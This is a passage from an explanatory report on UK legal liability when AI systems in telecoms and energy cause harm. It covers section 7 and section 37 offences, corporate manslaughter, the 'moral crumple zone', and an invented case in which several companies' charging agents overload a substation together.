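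The outcome of the case would probably depend on the change log and the alarm log. If an alarm sounded at 18:05 and nobody tried to restore the old settings until 20:30, the company went 145 of the 240 minutes without trying the obvious remedy. BT's penalty for the 2023 failure of 999 was partly for this kind of poor preparation.

Ofcom could not fine the integrator or the developer for this breach unless they were telecom providers. The company could claim some of its costs under its contracts, but it might not be able to pass on the fine. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the Court of Appeal refused to let a company recover a competition penalty from the directors and employees it blamed. The company and its shareholders would therefore probably bear most of the cost.

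If someone had died while waiting for an ambulance, manslaughter would be hard to prove. The CPS says that when a case concerns a failure to act, prosecutors must prove that the person would have survived, or would not have died when they did, without the gross breach. Evidence that calls failed for four hours would not prove this for any particular patient.

If the integrator had recommended a test with evening levels of traffic and the company had skipped it, the company would probably face a penalty rather than just an arguable case, because the test was designed to find this type of fault. An overnight update to the model would matter less, because the company could test the finished configuration before using it, whichever version of the model had written it. The water company couldn't test its agent's commands first, because they took effect immediately.

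### Engineers, managers and directors

Individuals can also commit offences. Section 7 of the 1974 Act requires employees to take reasonable care for their own safety and that of anyone their work may affect. Under section 37, directors, managers and similar officers are guilty alongside the company if its offence happened with their consent or connivance, or was attributable to their neglect.

| Charge | Who could face it after the line worker's death | What the prosecution must show | Penalty |
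|---|---|---|---|
| Section 7 | The supervisor or the control engineer | A failure to take reasonable care | Up to two years in prison |
| Section 37 | A director or senior manager | An offence by the company, with the person's consent, connivance or neglect | Up to two years in prison |
| Gross negligence manslaughter | Any individual | A grossly negligent breach of a duty of care that caused the death | Up to life in prison |
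| Corporate manslaughter | The company | A gross breach that caused the death, with senior management's failings a substantial element | A fine, normally £180,000 to £20 million |

The supervisor is at greater legal risk than the engineer. He skipped a test he knew was compulsory, which would have protected the crew whatever had gone wrong with the plan. Weightmans' *Focus on… Section 7 of the Health and Safety at Work etc* says an employee is more culpable if there is evidence of flagrant disregard for the law or wilful blindness to the risk. The engineer may have worked at the speed the company expected. The CPS describes section 7 charges as rare, because investigators usually concentrate on the employer and its managers.

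A director is unlikely to be found neglectful solely for not understanding how a language model works, but might be for ignoring a report that engineers had caught six dangerous omissions. Arranging never to receive such reports would give the director little more protection from liability, because section 37 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* covers neglect as well as deliberate consent.

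Corporate manslaughter is much harder to prove than a breach of section 2. The company's conduct must fall far below what could reasonably be expected, and a one-off failure may not be enough. However, the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* (2007) explain that liability depends on gross negligence in how the organisation runs its activities, so the prosecution does not need to find one grossly negligent person. This test suits an AI failure, where several people may each have made a small mistake in buying, testing and supervising the product. A jury can consider earlier near misses, cost-cutting and failures to follow the company's own procedures.

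Prosecutions are uncommon but continue. Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) reports that Cotswold Rainwater Services pleaded guilty and was fined £450,000 after a guttering engineer was electrocuted in 2024. Greenfeeds was fined £2 million after two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed, and a senior manager was jailed for 13 years for gross negligence manslaughter. None of Kingsley Napley's recent examples involves a utility or AI.

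Prosecutors gained another option this summer. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes an organisation guilty of an offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. Dechert's *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the section came into force on 29 June and covers health and safety offences. Kingsley Napley notes that having reasonable procedures is no defence for the company. But the section applies only if a human manager has committed an offence. If the network company's managers were all mildly careless but none was criminally so, section 250 would not apply, though the 2007 Act still could.

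The 2007 Act can also apply to suppliers, including foreign ones, if the fatal harm happens in the UK. The CPS says prosecutors should consider each company in a chain separately and could charge more than one. The main obstacle to charging a developer is that it must have owed the person who died a duty of care under the law of negligence, and duties under the 1974 Act do not count. The taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will often owe no such duty of care.

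### The moral crumple zone

In the first case, a news report might accurately say that a control engineer approved a fatal plan in 50 seconds, but not mention that the company had given him too many plans to check. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person can take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

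Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators turned off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much cooling water. It had too little, but the control room gave them a misleading picture of the water level. Managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging. News reports nevertheless focused on human error.

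Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control. They raised the nose when they needed to lower it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus had begun replacing this type of sensor, but not yet on that plane.

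The pilots did make serious mistakes, and so did the Three Mile Island operators. Elish argues that accounts of an accident can stop at those mistakes and leave out the people who designed the equipment or decided how to run it. She contrasts these accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case, the manufacturer got the blame. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had traced the fault to its software before most of the public heard about it.

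A legal duty on the company makes the engineer less likely to become a crumple zone in court. Prosecutors can charge the network company without proving that the engineer did anything wrong, and it cannot defend itself simply by blaming him. At Croydon, both companies pleaded guilty and a jury acquitted the driver. In Arizona, by contrast, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian properly, and Uber had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

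The *Nelson* argument still gives the company a reason to blame its staff. A procedure under which the engineer "must verify every plan" would support that argument, even if he never had time to follow the procedure. The approval log therefore matters to the engineer as well as the company. If it shows that everyone approved plans in about 50 seconds and that managers knew, the problem was clearly the system of work.

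The duty also cannot stop a company from dismissing the engineer or a newspaper from naming him. Elish writes about public blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. That blame can badly harm an employee who is never charged.

The duty may also move the crumple zone instead of removing it. A small operator could take the blame for a fault in a developer's model that it cannot inspect or change, much as the engineer did for the plan. The comparison is imperfect because the operator chose to buy the product and could have kept its old method, whereas the engineer probably had no say in either decision.

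### When several companies' agents interact

In its September 2026 vision for AI in the energy system, the UK government gives the example of hundreds of agents responding to the same signal and together causing an unusual local price. Investigators would need to ask "how was the system set up to make decisions like that?", which would be more useful than asking who made the decision.

In a fourth invented case, a substation can safely carry 60 megawatts (MW), and one night its customers are using 45 MW. The price of electricity falls. Four companies have agents that control batteries and car chargers, and each agent responds by starting 6 MW of charging. The total reaches 69 MW, the substation disconnects automatically and 30,000 homes lose power.

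| Number of companies charging | Total load | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 MW | Safe |
| 2 | 57 MW | Safe |
| 3 | 63 MW | Overload |
| 4 | 69 MW | Overload |

Any three of the four companies were enough to overload the substation, so the power would still have failed if any one of them had not been involved. Under the usual "but for" test of causation, a defendant causes harm only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct, so none of the four caused the power cut.

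Civil law has a partial answer. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, describe the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one of which uses an AI system. Both negligently discharge waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold. A court could hold both plants liable because each made a material contribution to the damage. But this principle applies only where there are several wrongdoers (Deka Chambers, *You could be liable for not using AI*, 2026). The four charging companies followed a public price and kept within their own limits. If none was negligent, their contributions to the overload would not make them liable.

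The company that runs the substation has its own duty under the 2002 electricity regulations to prevent interruptions so far as is reasonably practicable, whoever creates the extra demand. It could have limited how much power each company's chargers drew at once, or installed a device to disconnect the chargers before the homes. It would therefore have to answer for the substation, although it could fairly argue that it did not know how the agents would behave.

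Suppose each charging company also had a duty to cooperate, which required it to tell the network company how much charging its agent could start and at what price. The network company could then see that four lots of 6 MW, added to the existing 45 MW, would exceed the limit. It could divide the spare 15 MW equally, allowing each company 3.75 MW. In this simple case, the two duties together would have prevented the power cut.

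The 2002 regulations already require generators, distributors, suppliers and meter operators to share information and cooperate so that they can comply. A company that only controls car chargers may not belong to any of these groups. The general health and safety rules on cooperation would not help much either, because they apply to employers that share a workplace.

Even a wider duty might fail with agents that adapt to prices and to each other. A figure a charging company supplied in January could be wrong by March. The government warns that a routine model update might subtly change how batteries operate across a region. It also suggests that a large company with advanced AI could shape a local market in ways the network company cannot fully observe. Even if the companies shared everything they knew about their own agents, they might still not know what the agents would do together.

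Croydon is another reason for doubt, because an agreement to report on safety did not close the gap between the two companies. Construction law deals with such gaps by making one company responsible for coordination. If a project has more than one contractor, the client must appoint a principal contractor to plan and coordinate the building work, but the other contractors keep their own duties.

An electricity version could give that role to the local network company, with NESO responsible for interactions across the country. Both would need the power to see each agent's limits, require joint simulations and disconnect an agent that behaved dangerously, because it would be unfair to hold NESO responsible for agents it couldn't see or stop.

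The government has not proposed such a role. It asked how to maintain accountability when a failure results from the system's cumulative behaviour, and responses closed on 6 November. It plans to publish an AI strategy for clean energy, but Ofgem says it has not tried to anticipate changes that would transform the whole system in its current guidance. If the substation failed today, the network company would have to explain why it had not protected its customers, but probably nobody would have had a duty to test the four agents together.
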